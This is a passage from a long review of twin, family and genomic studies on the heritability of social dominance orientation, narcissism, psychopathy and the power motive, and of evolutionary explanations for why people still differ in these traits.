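Kleppestø, Czajkowski and colleagues (2019), in *Correlations between social dominance orientation and political attitudes reflect common genetic underpinnings*, studied 1,987 Norwegian twins with an average age of about 64. They had invited a random sample from the national twin registry, and 64 per cent took part. Heritability was 37 per cent for support for domination and 24 per cent for anti-egalitarianism. Shared family environment had no detectable effect on either, and the results were similar for men and women.

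The difference between the two parts of SDO may be partly an artefact of the questionnaire's wording. In the Norwegian version, every statement about domination favoured domination and every statement about equality favoured equality. Ho and colleagues had balanced the wording in SDO7 to avoid this. A habit of agreeing with statements could make the two parts look more separate than they are, and some of the apparent genetic influence on each part could be genetic influence on that habit.

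Bratko and colleagues then studied 415 pairs of Croatian twins aged 19 to 28. The correlation in SDO was 0.42 for identical twins and 0.23 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 38 per cent by the simple formula. Their statistical models, which estimate genetic and environmental effects together, gave 46 per cent for SDO alone and 41 per cent when personality traits were included. They chose an estimate of about 40 per cent, since heritability can't exceed the correlation between identical twins. Here too, shared family environment had no detectable effect.

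These estimates are for questionnaire scores, which contain random measurement error. The Croatian scale had a reliability of 0.74, so a heritability of 41 per cent for its scores implies about 55 per cent for whatever the scale measures consistently. The German figures are harder to compare with the later studies because they were already corrected for this error and still gave only 8 per cent. Sampling error, the Norwegians' older age and differences between countries could all have contributed to the difference between the German and later results. Only about a third of the Croatian twins contacted took part, and volunteers may differ from people who don't take part.

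### Genes that SDO shares with other traits

Twin studies can also show why two traits go together. Researchers can check whether one twin's SDO predicts the other's views on immigration. If it does so better for identical twins than for fraternal twins, some of the same genetic influences probably affect both traits. The *genetic correlation* measures how far these influences coincide, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The *environmental correlation* measures how far experiences unique to one twin affect both traits.

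Kleppestø and colleagues asked the Norwegian twins about six policies: harsher punishment, strict immigration control, accepting more asylum seekers, stronger unions, deporting the Roma and cutting foreign aid. The genetic correlation between SDO and these attitudes averaged 0.51, while the environmental correlation averaged 0.08. So experiences that made one twin's SDO higher than the other's did little, on average, to make their views on these policies differ.

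The second figure is probably too low. Random errors in one questionnaire are unrelated to those in another, and because they count as individual environment, they pull the environmental correlation towards zero. Kleppestø and colleagues reply that the two parts of SDO had an environmental correlation of 0.37, so random errors can't have hidden every such correlation. But both parts came from a single questionnaire, so the twins' mood or answering habits could have produced that 0.37.

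The low environmental correlation also seems to conflict with the New Zealand panel studies, in which a rise in a person's SDO came before a rise in prejudice. Both findings can be true if such changes are small compared with the lasting differences between people. A high genetic correlation also doesn't show that genes act on each attitude directly. Genes may affect SDO, which then affects politics, or they may lead people into jobs and friendships that shape both.

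*The genetic underpinnings of right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation* (Kleppestø, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same Norwegian twins, found a genetic correlation of 0.78 between the two attitudes. This is surprisingly high, since Duckitt's dual-process model traces them to different roots. Another analysis of these twins, *Attachment and political personality are heritable and distinct systems* (Kleppestø, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024), found no sign that shared family experiences link the two attitudes to each other or to how secure people feel in close relationships. That counts against theories that children model their politics on their early bonds with their parents.

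The overlap with personality is smaller. Bratko and colleagues used a questionnaire that measures six broad traits instead of five. The added trait, *honesty-humility*, describes people who are sincere, fair and modest and care little about wealth or status. Its genetic correlation with SDO was −0.31, and the correlation for openness to experience was −0.30. The analysis also included emotionality, which covers anxiety and sentimentality. About 81 per cent of the genetic influence on SDO was separate from all three traits.

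This is the nearest thing to a genetic comparison between wanting one's group on top and wanting to be on top oneself. Honesty-humility is at best an indirect, reversed measure of personal ambition, because it also covers telling the truth and not cheating. But the modest overlap fits Pratto and colleagues' finding that SDO is largely distinct from a wish to lead.

### Adding parents, brothers and sisters

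Twins alone provide only two correlations, one for identical and one for fraternal pairs, so researchers can't use them to estimate many influences at once. Including parents and other siblings lets researchers estimate more. The resemblance between mothers and fathers shows how much people tend to have children with partners similar to themselves. If fraternal twins are more alike than other siblings, who share just as many genes on average, being twins must add to their similarity. Comparing parents with their children helps show whether parents affect them beyond the genes they pass on.

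Kandler and colleagues used this design with 1,440 German twin families, in which 5,089 people aged 13 or over answered questions on SDO and authoritarianism. The twins were about 15, 21 or 27 years old. The SDO scale had only four statements and a poor reliability of about 0.5, so the researchers also ran an analysis that estimated and removed measurement error.

In that analysis, individual environment accounted for 37 per cent of the differences in SDO, compared with 14 per cent for authoritarianism. The total genetic share was about the same for both attitudes, whereas in the earlier German sample authoritarianism was far more heritable than SDO.

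Parents' attitudes seemed to affect their children's authoritarianism beyond the genes they passed on, but not their SDO. A child of authoritarian parents tends to get both the genes and a home that encourages the attitude, and this combination accounted for about 17 per cent of the differences in authoritarianism but a negligible share of those in SDO. Kandler and colleagues suggest that this is because obedience and religion are part of daily family life, while the ranking of groups matters mainly outside the home. If so, Ruffman and colleagues' finding that New Zealand children have higher SDO when their mothers do may reflect genes more than what the mothers taught.

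Environments that only twins share also affected both attitudes. Fraternal twins were more alike than other siblings, perhaps because they have the same friends or influence each other. For authoritarianism, this effect was stronger in the older groups, which would be unexpected if it came from living together. Kandler and colleagues suggest that this is because young adults discuss politics more with their friends and their twin.

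This finding makes the simpler studies harder to interpret, because if identical twins influence each other more than fraternal twins do, some of that influence will look like heritability. Kleppestø and colleagues note that when researchers tested for such problems in studies of political ideology, the effect on heritability estimates was small or negligible. Nobody seems to have run the same test for social dominance orientation (SDO).

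Kandler and colleagues had expected genetic influence to grow with age, as young people leave home and choose surroundings that suit them. Their heritability estimates for SDO did rise with age, but the rise could have been due to chance, and each age group was fairly small. The other studies don't suggest a large rise either, since the estimates for Norwegians in their sixties were no higher than those for Croatians in their twenties.

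### The dark triad

Most early twin studies of the dark triad were small. According to ScienceAlert's *Large twin study reveals a surprise about narcissism*, a 1993 study of 175 twin pairs estimated the heritability of narcissism at about 60 per cent.

Veselka, Aitken Schermer and Vernon (2011), in *Beyond the Big Five*, measured narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in 358 identical and 98 fraternal twin pairs from Canada and the United States. Genes and individual environment accounted for all the differences in narcissism and psychopathy. Identical and fraternal twins were equally alike in Machiavellianism, however, which implies a heritability of zero and an effect of shared environment.

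The result for Machiavellianism is unusual because shared environment rarely matters this much for personality. Children might learn at home that people can't be trusted, and the older questionnaire that Veselka and colleagues used measures cynicism as well as manipulation. But with only 98 fraternal pairs, the margin of error on the fraternal correlation alone is nearly 0.2 either way, and the formula doubles any error in it. A single study of this size can't show that Machiavellianism isn't heritable.

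Estimates also depend on which part of a trait researchers measure. Luo, Cai and Song (2014), in *A Behavioral Genetic Study of Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Dimensions of Narcissism*, gave 304 pairs of twins in Beijing separate questionnaires on grandiosity (an inflated view of oneself) and entitlement (expecting special treatment from others). Grandiosity was 23 per cent heritable and entitlement 35 per cent. More than 90 per cent of the genetic influence on each did not affect the other, so two people can score high on narcissism for largely different genetic reasons.

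The best evidence comes from *Narcissism Runs in Families due to Genetics* (Back, Instinske and colleagues, 2026), which covered 6,715 people: twins, their parents and siblings, and the twins' romantic partners. Genes and individual environment each accounted for half of the differences in narcissism, and shared family environment accounted for none. The resemblance between parents and children was entirely genetic. This study is not fully independent of the one by Kandler and colleagues, because both used data from the same German project and two researchers worked on both.

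Petrova (2026), in *Narcissism runs in the family, but not because of parenting*, reports that parents tended to resemble each other in narcissism and that the results did not differ reliably between age groups. The model also suggested that narcissistic parents might slightly discourage narcissism in their children, though the researchers consider this tentative.

These results are hard to reconcile with two popular theories of narcissism, that it is a defence against cold parents or that it comes from too much praise. If either were the main cause, children raised in the same home should be more alike than their genes alone would make them. Parents could still matter if they treat their children differently, say by praising one and criticising the other, since that counts as individual environment. Back and colleagues suggest looking for causes outside the home, such as friends, partners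 and repeated gains in status at work.

The adult questionnaire in this study is useful for studying power because it is mostly about wanting things, with statements such as "I tend to want others to admire me" and "I tend to seek prestige and status". This is close to what Suessenbach and colleagues call the prestige motive, so the study is fairly good evidence that the wish for status is partly heritable, but it provides much less evidence on the wish to control others. The adolescent questionnaire was different and included "I am good at getting people to do things my way", which is about having influence.

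Psychopathy has a longer research record, much of it from studies of children. A review in *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* describes genetic influence on psychopathic traits in adolescents and adults as moderate to high, with little or no effect of shared environment. Results for children are more mixed.

| Sample | What researchers measured | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Twins aged 7 | Extreme callousness and lack of emotion | 67% |
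| Twins aged 9 to 10 | Callous and manipulative traits | 64% in boys, 49% in girls |
| Twins aged 9 to 10 | Impulsive and antisocial traits | 46% in boys, 58% in girls |

These figures for children provide little evidence about the pursuit of power, because they don't cover boldness, the part of psychopathy that may help people become leaders.

### Assertiveness and the search for particular genes

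Extraversion, which includes assertiveness, predicted who gained power in the studies by Anderson and colleagues. Reviews that Bratko and colleagues cite put the heritability of broad personality traits at about 40 per cent, with a negligible effect of shared environment. The same is probably roughly true of assertiveness, though one part of a trait can differ from the whole, as grandiosity and entitlement do.

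Twin studies of personality tend to give heritability estimates close to 50 per cent, while family and adoption studies give 20 to 30 per cent. One reason may be that some genes act only in combination. Identical twins share every combination, but a parent and child share few of them, so such effects make identical twins especially alike. In that case, the twin formula overstates heritability, because it assumes that each gene adds its effect separately.

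Genome-wide association studies test a very large number of common DNA variants in many people, rather than comparing relatives, to see which are slightly more frequent among high scorers. For the Big Five, they have found many variants with tiny effects. Together, the common variants account for less than half of the heritability that twin studies suggest. Rare variants that these scans miss could explain some of the gap, and twin studies may also overstate heritability.

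Little of this work is directly about power. ScienceAlert reports that Back and colleagues knew of no genome-wide study that included a measure of narcissism. There is no single "gene for power", since even the best-studied personality traits are not determined by one gene.

### What a heritability figure does not mean

A heritability of 40 per cent for social dominance orientation (SDO) means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in SDO among the people in a group. It can't be used to divide one person's score into a part from genes and a part from upbringing, because a person needs both genes and experience to have any attitudes at all.

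Heritability also doesn't measure how easily a trait can change, as Bratko and colleagues note about their own results. If a new school curriculum lowered every Norwegian's SDO by one point, identical and fraternal twins would each be as alike as before, so heritability would not change. New Zealanders' SDO dipped briefly during the 2020 lockdown, although their genes had not changed.

A heritability figure applies only to the population and time it came from. If every child in a country had a very similar upbringing, environments would differ less, and genes would account for a larger share of the remaining variation. Twin studies also can't detect an influence that everyone in the sample shares. Kleppestø and colleagues note that dominant groups tend to have higher social dominance orientation in more unequal countries. All the twins in their study lived in Norway, so it couldn't detect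 this effect.

Heritability within groups can't explain differences between them. The Norwegian men scored higher than the women, by 0.26 standard deviations on domination and 0.18 on anti-egalitarianism. Even if genes accounted for 37 per cent of the differences in support for domination among men, and the same among women, the gap between the sexes could come entirely from how society treats them, or it could be partly genetic. The twin correlations within each sex would be the same either way.

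Genes can also affect the desire for power indirectly, through a person's social experiences. Suppose genes make Anna tall and confident-looking, people defer to her from childhood, and she learns to enjoy it. In a twin study, her enjoyment of power would count as genetic, because an identical twin would have had much the same experience. The New Zealand studies of jobs suggest a similar route for SDO, since people high in it tend to move into work that serves powerful groups, and such work may raise it slightly further. Kleppestø and colleagues regard these indirect effects as a proper part of heritability. That is reasonable, but it means that a high heritability estimate doesn't rule out a social cause that someone could change.

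Heritability also does not show that a trait evolved for a purpose. Bratko and colleagues cite a very large review in which the average heritability across all kinds of human traits was 49 per cent, so the figures for SDO and narcissism are ordinary. Kleppestø and colleagues suggest that natural selection may preserve both egalitarian and hierarchical attitudes, but their twin data cannot test this.

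### The missing study of nPower

The largest gap in this research is still the need for power (nPower). Its scores are noisy, so a twin study would need a large sample. Suppose nPower, measured without noise, has a heritability of 50 per cent and shared environment has no effect. Scores from sessions a month apart correlate at 0.52, so identical twins' scores would correlate at about 0.26 and fraternal twins' at about 0.13. Researchers would need about 850 pairs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

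Averaging each twin's scores across four story-writing sessions would raise the reliability to about 0.81, and about 300 pairs of each kind would then be enough. The Norwegian and German projects have recruited samples of roughly this size, but finding 1,200 people willing to write stories four times would be difficult.

Twin researchers also seem not to have used the separate scales for the dominance, prestige and leadership motives, or the experiments in which people pay to set a stranger's earnings. These measure the wish for power more directly than SDO or narcissism scales do. Until someone gives them to twins, the evidence that the wish for power itself is heritable comes from how often related traits are heritable. Almost every personality trait studied in twins is partly heritable, so the power motive probably is too, but nobody knows how heritable it is.

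## Why natural selection leaves people different

If the power motive is partly heritable, as most traits are, it is puzzling that people still differ in it so much. The anthropologist Michael Gurven, in UC Santa Barbara's *Studying the Evolutionary Benefit of Personality Traits*, says that people with higher status in traditional communities tend to marry earlier and raise more children. If a stronger power motive led to more children, the gene variants behind it would spread, and people who would rather not run anything should have become rare long ago.

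When many genes influence a trait, selection changes its average in each generation by roughly the heritability multiplied by the reproductive advantage the trait gives. If the drive for rank were 40 per cent heritable, and each extra standard deviation of it brought 5 per cent more children, the average drive would rise by 0.40 × 0.05, or 0.02 standard deviations, per generation. After 100 generations, or a little under 3,000 years, it would have risen by 2 standard deviations, and the typical person would be as driven as the top 2 or 3 per cent had been at the start.

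The differences between people would take much longer to disappear, because each genetic variant has a tiny effect. A variant that raised the drive by 0.02 standard deviations would raise the number of children by only 0.1 per cent, and would need thousands of generations to spread. So it isn't surprising that some genetic differences remain, but it is more surprising that the average drive has not risen much higher and that people with little drive for rank are still common.

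One explanation is that the power motive has no effect on how many children people have, so selection can't act on it. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review of evolutionary proposals, rejects this for personality in general, because personality affects survival, mating and reproduction in many species. It could still be true of the power motive, since nobody seems to have compared people's nPower with how many children they have. Researchers have mostly studied broad traits, above all extraversion. Extraversion is a reasonable stand-in because it predicted who gained power in the studies by Anderson and colleagues, but it also includes warmth and a liking for company.

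### Hawks and doves

Perhaps seeking rank works well only while few others do it. In the 1970s the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used a simple game to work out this idea, called *frequency dependence*. Animals meet in pairs to compete for a prize, such as a piece of territory. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove makes threats but gives way if the other animal attacks. Suppose the prize is worth 4 points and an injury takes away 10, where points stand for offspring.

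When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize (worth 4) or getting hurt (a loss of 10), so each can expect (4 − 10) ÷ 2, or −3. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize. When two doves meet, each wins half the time.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's average payoff | −3 | 4 |
| Dove's average payoff | 0 | 2 |

If a proportion *p* of the animals are hawks, a hawk averages −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 7*p*, and a dove averages 2 − 2*p*. Both average 1.2 when *p* is 0.4. With only 20 per cent hawks, hawks would do better than doves (2.6 against 1.6) and become more common. With 60 per cent hawks, they would meet one another so often that they would do worse than doves (−0.2 against 0.8) and become rarer. Selection therefore returns the population to 40 per cent hawks.

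Every animal does worse at this balance than it would in a population made up entirely of doves, where each would average 2. But an all-dove population could not last, because a lone hawk would get 4 from every encounter.

The hawk-dove game explains how aggressive and peaceful behaviour can persist side by side, but not why any individual sticks to one of them. If every animal fought at random in 40 per cent of its encounters, opponents would face the same risk as in a population where 40 per cent always fight and 60 per cent never do, and the payoffs would be 1.2 in both cases. The same is true of any other mixture in which opponents fight 40 per cent of the time, so nothing in the game preserves the differences between individuals.

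The theory can explain lasting differences between people only if it includes a reason why specialists do better than people who switch strategies. One plausible reason is that someone who never backs down may gain a reputation that deters rivals. Another is that intimidating or placating people may take practice. But these are additions to the hawk-dove game, and researchers would have to show that they apply to the human pursuit of rank.

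### Psychopaths and egalitarians

In 1995 the American psychologist Linda Mealey used frequency dependence to explain psychopathy. Most people cooperate and expect others to do the same, so a person who feels no guilt can exploit their trust. Cheating is an advantage while cheats are rare, but as they become common, people grow wary and punish cheating more, and the advantage shrinks.

Mealey thought this accounted for only some psychopaths, those whose genes dispose them to cheat whatever their upbringing. Selection should keep them a small and fairly constant share of every society and social class. Other people, in Mealey's account, cheat because they are badly placed to compete honestly, and their number should rise and fall with social conditions.

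Psychopathic traits are moderately to highly heritable, which fits the idea that psychopaths are an inherited type but would also fit almost any theory in which genes matter. The main problem with this idea is that psychopathy varies by degree. Sexual reproduction reshuffles gene variants in every generation, and when thousands of them each have a small effect, people vary along a smooth range. Producing a separate type would take something like a single genetic switch. Frequency dependence could still keep the average level of callousness stable, because wary victims would make life harder for all callous people. But as in the hawk-dove game, this would explain only the average and not the differences between people.

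It is also unclear whether psychopaths have about as many descendants as other people, as Mealey's theory implies they should at the balance point. The finding that psychopathic employees do their jobs worse doesn't test this, because a bad employee may have many children.

Kleppestø and colleagues make a similar proposal about social dominance orientation (SDO). They suggest that *balancing selection*, which keeps different variants in a population instead of letting one take over, may preserve both a preference for hierarchy and a preference for equality. Whether hoarding resources is an advantage depends on how plentiful they are, how hard they are to guard, and what everyone else is doing. Where a few strong individuals take everything, the rest gain by banding together, as low-ranking males do in several primate species. People may also seek out surroundings that suit them, so that someone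 who likes hierarchy ends up in an institution that rewards it.

The proposal is sensible, and its last part fits the New Zealand finding that people high in SDO tend to move into jobs serving powerful groups. Kleppestø and colleagues acknowledge that the plausibility of the rest depends on studies that test the selective mechanism directly. Such a study would have to show that people who favour hierarchy do better when they are rare, and none appears to exist.

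### Advantages that change with place and time

A bold temperament might also be an advantage in some surroundings and not in others. The British behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle argued that each of the Big Five traits has drawbacks as well as benefits, and that the best level of each depends on circumstances. He found that male extraverts were more likely to have affairs, and female extraverts to leave one relationship for another, behaviour that may have led to more children in the past. But extraverts were also more likely to be hospitalised for an accident or illness, and the children of extraverted women were more likely to live with a step-parent.

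*Fluctuating selection* of this kind could preserve differences if the advantage reverses. If boldness helps a lot in one place and a little in another, bold people will spread in both. Changes over time preserve differences less well than one might expect. If boldness is an advantage in most centuries and a slight disadvantage in the others, the variants behind it will usually spread through the whole population. Differences last more easily when neighbouring places favour different temperaments and people move between them. *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache*, a study of a people in Paraguay, adds that balancing selection needs environments that vary moderately. In a very stable environment everyone should end up alike, and in a very changeable one people should learn to adjust.

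The Tsimane of Bolivia provide one of the best human tests because they use little contraception and women average about nine births. Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues read a 43-item personality questionnaire aloud to 632 Tsimane and recorded how many children each had (*The Evolutionary Fitness of Personality Traits in a Small-Scale Subsistence Society*, 2014).

The men tended to have more children if they were more extraverted (an effect of 0.23, on a scale similar to a correlation), more conscientious (0.20), more open to experience (0.13) or less anxious (−0.17 for neuroticism). Agreeableness, which people high in the dark triad lack, had no detectable effect on men's fertility (0.06). None of these traits had much effect among the women overall, and the effect of extraversion was −0.04.

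This difference between the sexes can't by itself explain why variety persists, though it is often offered as a reason. Gene variants pass through men and women equally often, so selection depends on the average of the two effects. For extraversion the average is about 0.1, which is still an advantage. For selection to stay in balance, extraversion would have to disadvantage women about as much as it benefits men.

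Differences between regions are more promising. According to UC Santa Barbara, outgoing and industrious women had more children only in villages near the town, while in more remote areas these traits had no effect or the opposite one. The theory needs this kind of reversal, but the evidence for it is thin. Gurven and colleagues had seven personality measures and four outcomes for each sex, or 56 combinations, and region made a significant difference in six. Each combination allows three comparisons with the villages near town, so chance alone could produce about six. One result, that anxious women started having children relatively earlier in forest villages than near town, is too strong to dismiss as chance.

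The expected costs were also hard to find. Extraverted men got into more conflicts, but most of these were verbal, and outgoing people were, if anything, healthier. Industriousness in men was the only trait for which an intermediate level was best. Among Tsimane men, selection currently seems to favour outgoing people everywhere. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* (Fieder and Huber, 2026) cites a study of two American samples in which extraverts also had larger families.

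Neither population is a good guide to the distant past. Americans use contraception, and the Tsimane population has been doubling about every 17 years, which Gurven compares to pioneer conditions. Outgoing people may do especially well when there is land to spare. Still, extraverts had an advantage in two very different societies, which counts somewhat against the view that the benefits of extraversion fluctuate.

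### A steady supply of harmful mutations

Selection may also keep removing variants while new ones arise. According to *The evolution of personality disorders*, each person is born with around 70 new mutations, far more of which are harmful or neutral than helpful. About half of human genes play a part in the nervous system, so many mutations will affect the brain. A mutation that does only a little harm can persist for many generations before selection removes it. Biologists call the balance between new mutations and their removal *mutation-selection balance*. It would leave people different even if the differences were of no use.

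In 2007 the psychologists Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller argued that people differ in intelligence, where more is nearly always better, because new harmful mutations keep arising as selection removes old ones. For personality they preferred balancing selection as the explanation, since neither end of a trait such as extraversion is best everywhere. In *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, Penke and Jokela (2016) still thought the evidence fitted balancing selection on most personality traits.

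Mutation-selection balance makes two testable predictions. Harmful variants should be rare, so the common variants that genome scans pick up should explain little of the variation in a trait. Inbreeding should also shift people towards the less advantageous end of the trait. Everyone has two copies of most genes, and one working copy often makes up for a faulty one. A child whose parents share an ancestor, even a distant one, is more likely to inherit the same faulty variant from both, leaving no working copy to make up for it.

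Karin Verweij and colleagues tested both predictions in *Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality* (2012), using DNA from more than 8,000 people. Common variants accounted for an average of only 7.2 per cent of the differences in personality, although family studies put the total genetic share at about 30 per cent. People with more inbreeding in their ancestry scored at the less socially desirable end of three of the four traits. For example, they were more inclined to avoid harm and less inclined to seek novelty. The team concluded that the results were consistent with mutation-selection balance.

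Both findings look weaker in later work. Fieder and Huber cite a larger scan that put the share due to common variants at about 18 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the questionnaires, since Verweij's team used a different set of traits. But if the larger figure is right, there is much less left for rare variants to account for.

Fieder and Huber repeated the inbreeding test on the Big Five in about 7,800 people from Wisconsin. They measured the stretches of DNA in which a person's two copies are identical, a sign that the parents had a common ancestor. People one standard deviation above average in the total length of these stretches scored 0.042 standard deviations lower on openness, 0.028 lower on agreeableness and 0.027 lower on conscientiousness. They also scored 0.024 lower on extraversion, but this was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. The estimates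 for extraversion and agreeableness differ by far less than the margin of error, so these results don't show that harmful variants affect agreeableness but not extraversion.

These effects are very small. The results support the idea that harmful variants influence personality, but not that the variants revealed by inbreeding explain much of the variation in it. Fieder and Huber also suggest that low openness may once have protected people from infection or hostile neighbours, but their data do not test this.

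It isn't obvious whether mutations should raise or lower the power motive on average. If they mostly damaged whatever makes people seek rank, inbred people should want power less. If some mutations raised the motive and others lowered it, people would differ just as much, but inbreeding would not change the average, so this test would find no effect. Lukaszewski and von Rueden (2015), in *The Extraversion Continuum in Evolutionary Perspective*, think much of the genetic variation in personality is random noise of this sort.

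### One design that adjusts to the person

In 1990 the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that everyone has essentially the same mental machinery, with genetic differences limited mostly to minor variations. A complex system such as the eye or the mind depends on many genes working together. If people had different designs, sexual reproduction would mix the genes for them in every generation, and children would get parts that don't fit together.

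The argument is strong against the idea that some people have a mental mechanism for seeking power and others lack it. It is much weaker against differences in degree, because the same mechanism can work more strongly in some people than in others. Legs, for example, have the same design in everyone but differ in length for largely genetic reasons.

A psychological mechanism that everyone shares can still make people differ if it responds to their situation. Such a mechanism might make people more inclined to compete for rank when they are strong, healthy or attractive, and less inclined when they would probably lose. In *The Origins of Extraversion*, Lukaszewski and Roney (2011) applied this idea, called *facultative calibration*, to extraversion. They predicted that stronger and better-looking people would be more extraverted, because outgoing behaviour would have brought them more benefits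 and fewer risks.

If strength is inherited, a twin study would count the extraversion that strength produces as genetic. It would do the same with a desire for power that Anna developed because of her height. Researchers call this *reactive heritability*.

A single heritable quality such as strength can probably explain only a small part of the genetic differences in the drive for rank. Suppose strength is 50 per cent heritable, and one standard deviation of strength raises the drive by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be a large effect in this field. Genes for strength would then account for 0.3² × 0.5, or 4.5 per cent, of the differences in the drive. If the drive is 40 per cent heritable, this is only about a ninth of the genetic share. It would take the combined effects of several such qualities to explain most of that share.

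Haysom, Mitchem and colleagues (2015), in *A test of the facultative calibration/reactive heritability model of extraversion*, looked for the effect in 1,659 twins and their siblings. They compared extraversion with facial attractiveness, intelligence, height in men and body mass. Only attractiveness had the predicted link, and it explained at most a few per cent of the genetic variation in extraversion.

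Lukaszewski and Roney (2015), in *Reactive heritability of extraversion*, replied that Haysom's team had used poor measures. Height is only a rough guide to strength, and a single photograph of a face leaves out the body, voice and movement. They also argued that people adjust to how strong or attractive they believe they are compared with those around them, and Haysom's team had not measured these beliefs.

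The objection about height is fair. The objection about beliefs makes the theory harder to test, because the beliefs could result from confidence rather than cause it. Confident people may overrate their strength, as narcissistic students overrated their intelligence in Paulhus and Williams's study. *An integrative study of facultative personality calibration* describes the earlier evidence as strong for people's views of themselves but mixed for objective physical measures such as strength.

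The best evidence for Lukaszewski and Roney's hypothesis comes from another study of the Tsimane. Men and women with greater upper-body strength, and those with more locally valued knowledge, were more extraverted and more inclined towards helpful leadership. When the researchers controlled for strength and knowledge, the estimated heritability of both traits fell. The leadership result is the closest this research comes to the power motive. But the researchers estimated heritability from family trees, which can't fully separate the effects of genes from those of a shared home. Strong, knowledgeable families may also teach their children to lead.

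*Research by Psychologists Seeks to Understand Variations in Extraversion*, UC Santa Barbara's publicity for the original paper, attributed most of the variation in extraversion to calibration. But four years later, Lukaszewski and Roney wrote that most of the genetic variation in extraversion would remain unexplained even if future studies supported their hypothesis.

People might also adjust to early conditions, such as a harsh or unpredictable home. Mealey's second kind of psychopath and Duckitt's account of SDO both fit this pattern. But since twin and family studies find little effect of a shared home on SDO, narcissism or psychopathy in adults, the conditions that matter would mostly have to be ones that siblings don't share, such as an illness or their rank among schoolmates. Kleppestø and colleagues combine the two ideas, suggesting that inherited tendencies, fighting ability and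 place in society together set a person's level of SDO.

### What recent genetic data favour

Since 2020, very large genetic studies have allowed researchers to compare some of these explanations. Del Giudice (2025), in *Are heritable individual differences just genetic noise?*, reports that most measurable human traits, like the Big Five, depend on a very large number of variants, both common and rare. Variants with larger effects tend to be rarer and more recent, as expected if selection keeps removing harmful variants, since it removes the most harmful ones fastest.

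| Explanation | What it predicts in the genes | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| A few variants that selection keeps in balance | Old, common variants with noticeable effects | Many variants with small effects, and mostly no sign of balancing selection |
| A steady supply of harmful mutations | Larger effects in rarer, younger variants | This pattern in most traits |
| Calibration to strength or looks | Genes for strength or looks that also influence personality | A small overlap for attractiveness, and mixed results for strength |

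The data count most strongly against the idea of a separate genetic type, such as Mealey's inherited psychopath or a human equivalent of the hawk that always fights. They also weaken Penke and Jokela's 2016 case for balancing selection, because researchers have since looked for it directly and mostly failed to find it.

Del Giudice thinks some scholars go too far in concluding that inherited differences in personality are useless or harmful. Del Giudice also thinks the tests for balancing selection are much less informative than many people believe. These tests often look for particular variants that have persisted for a very long time. But if thousands of variants influence boldness, selection could preserve a mixture of bold and cautious people while the individual variants came and went.

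Most variants also affect more than one trait. A variant that makes people slightly more ambitious may also make them slightly more prone to heart disease, and selection may remove it because of the heart disease. So selection against such a variant doesn't show that ambition itself is harmful.

None of these studies measured the power motive. There appears to be no genome scan of nPower, or of the separate motives for dominance, prestige and leadership. The same genetic pattern turns up in most traits, so it probably holds for the power motive too. If so, a constant supply of mutations is the safest explanation for at least some of the inherited differences. It is much riskier to infer that power-hungry people had more children from the fact that extraverts did. An extravert may gain friends and allies by being good company, while someone who wants to control others may provoke the sort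 of resistance that Ronay and colleagues found among the followers of dominant leaders.

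## Whether ability or opportunity makes people seek power

Cognitive ability has almost no link with the traits that go with seeking power. This contradicts the idea that intelligence affects the drive for rank in the way that strength and good looks are supposed to, with clever people wanting power more because they are better at getting it. It is harder to rule out that people want power about equally but differ in their chances of getting it, though people who get the same chance of power respond to it very differently.

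### Clever people are hardly more dominant

Psychologists measure cognitive ability with tests of reasoning, vocabulary and similar skills. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so researchers combine the results into a score for general ability. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, pooled studies that compared these scores with personality.

| Trait | People studied | Correlation with general ability |
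|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 418,630 | 0.09 |
| Ambition | 46,473 | 0.05 |
| Narcissism | 8,609 | 0.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 3,247 | 0.01 |
| Extraversion | 393,929 | −0.01 |
| Assertiveness | 2,061 | −0.02 |
| Grandiosity and intimidation | 4,245 | −0.08 |
| Openness to experience, for comparison | 280,446 | 0.21 |

Dominance here means a personality trait, roughly a habit of taking charge, not a reputation for frightening people. Its link with ability is positive but tiny. Someone in the top 2 or 3 per cent for ability would have about a 57 per cent chance of being above average in dominance. People with the same ability score would still differ in dominance almost as much as people in general do.

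Even this small link is uncertain. Project Talent, a large American survey, supplied most of the participants in the data on several traits. *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* repeats the analysis without that survey, and the correlation between ability and industriousness falls from 0.27 to 0.10. The dominance figure covers a similar number of people, so it probably depends on the same survey.

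The assertiveness figure comes from only 11 small samples, but Stanek and Ones also found zero correlation between assertiveness and fluid ability, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, in 41,668 people. Consistent with this, *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?*, a study of members of the high-IQ society Mensa, notes that only two of the Big Five traits, openness and neuroticism, have shown reproducible links with giftedness.

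Ambition is the trait in the table closest to a wish for power, and its correlation with ability varied from study to study. After correcting for measurement error, Stanek and Ones estimated that the true correlation could be as low as −0.16 in some settings and as high as 0.29 in others. So more able people may tend to be more ambitious in one profession and less ambitious in another. The table has no figure for nPower, which questionnaires don't capture.

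### Dark traits and intelligence

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) found almost no relationship between intelligence and the three dark traits, which are narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, excluding prisoners and psychiatric patients, the average correlations were between −0.05 and 0.03. Neither of the two hypotheses the paper tested therefore holds in general. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that intelligent people are more likely to exploit others because they can get away with it, and the "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they can't succeed by more respectable means.

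Both could still be true of different people and cancel out. There is a hint of this for Machiavellianism, which correlated at 0.08 with ability among students and −0.04 among other adults. But these correlations are tiny too, and the second could easily be chance.

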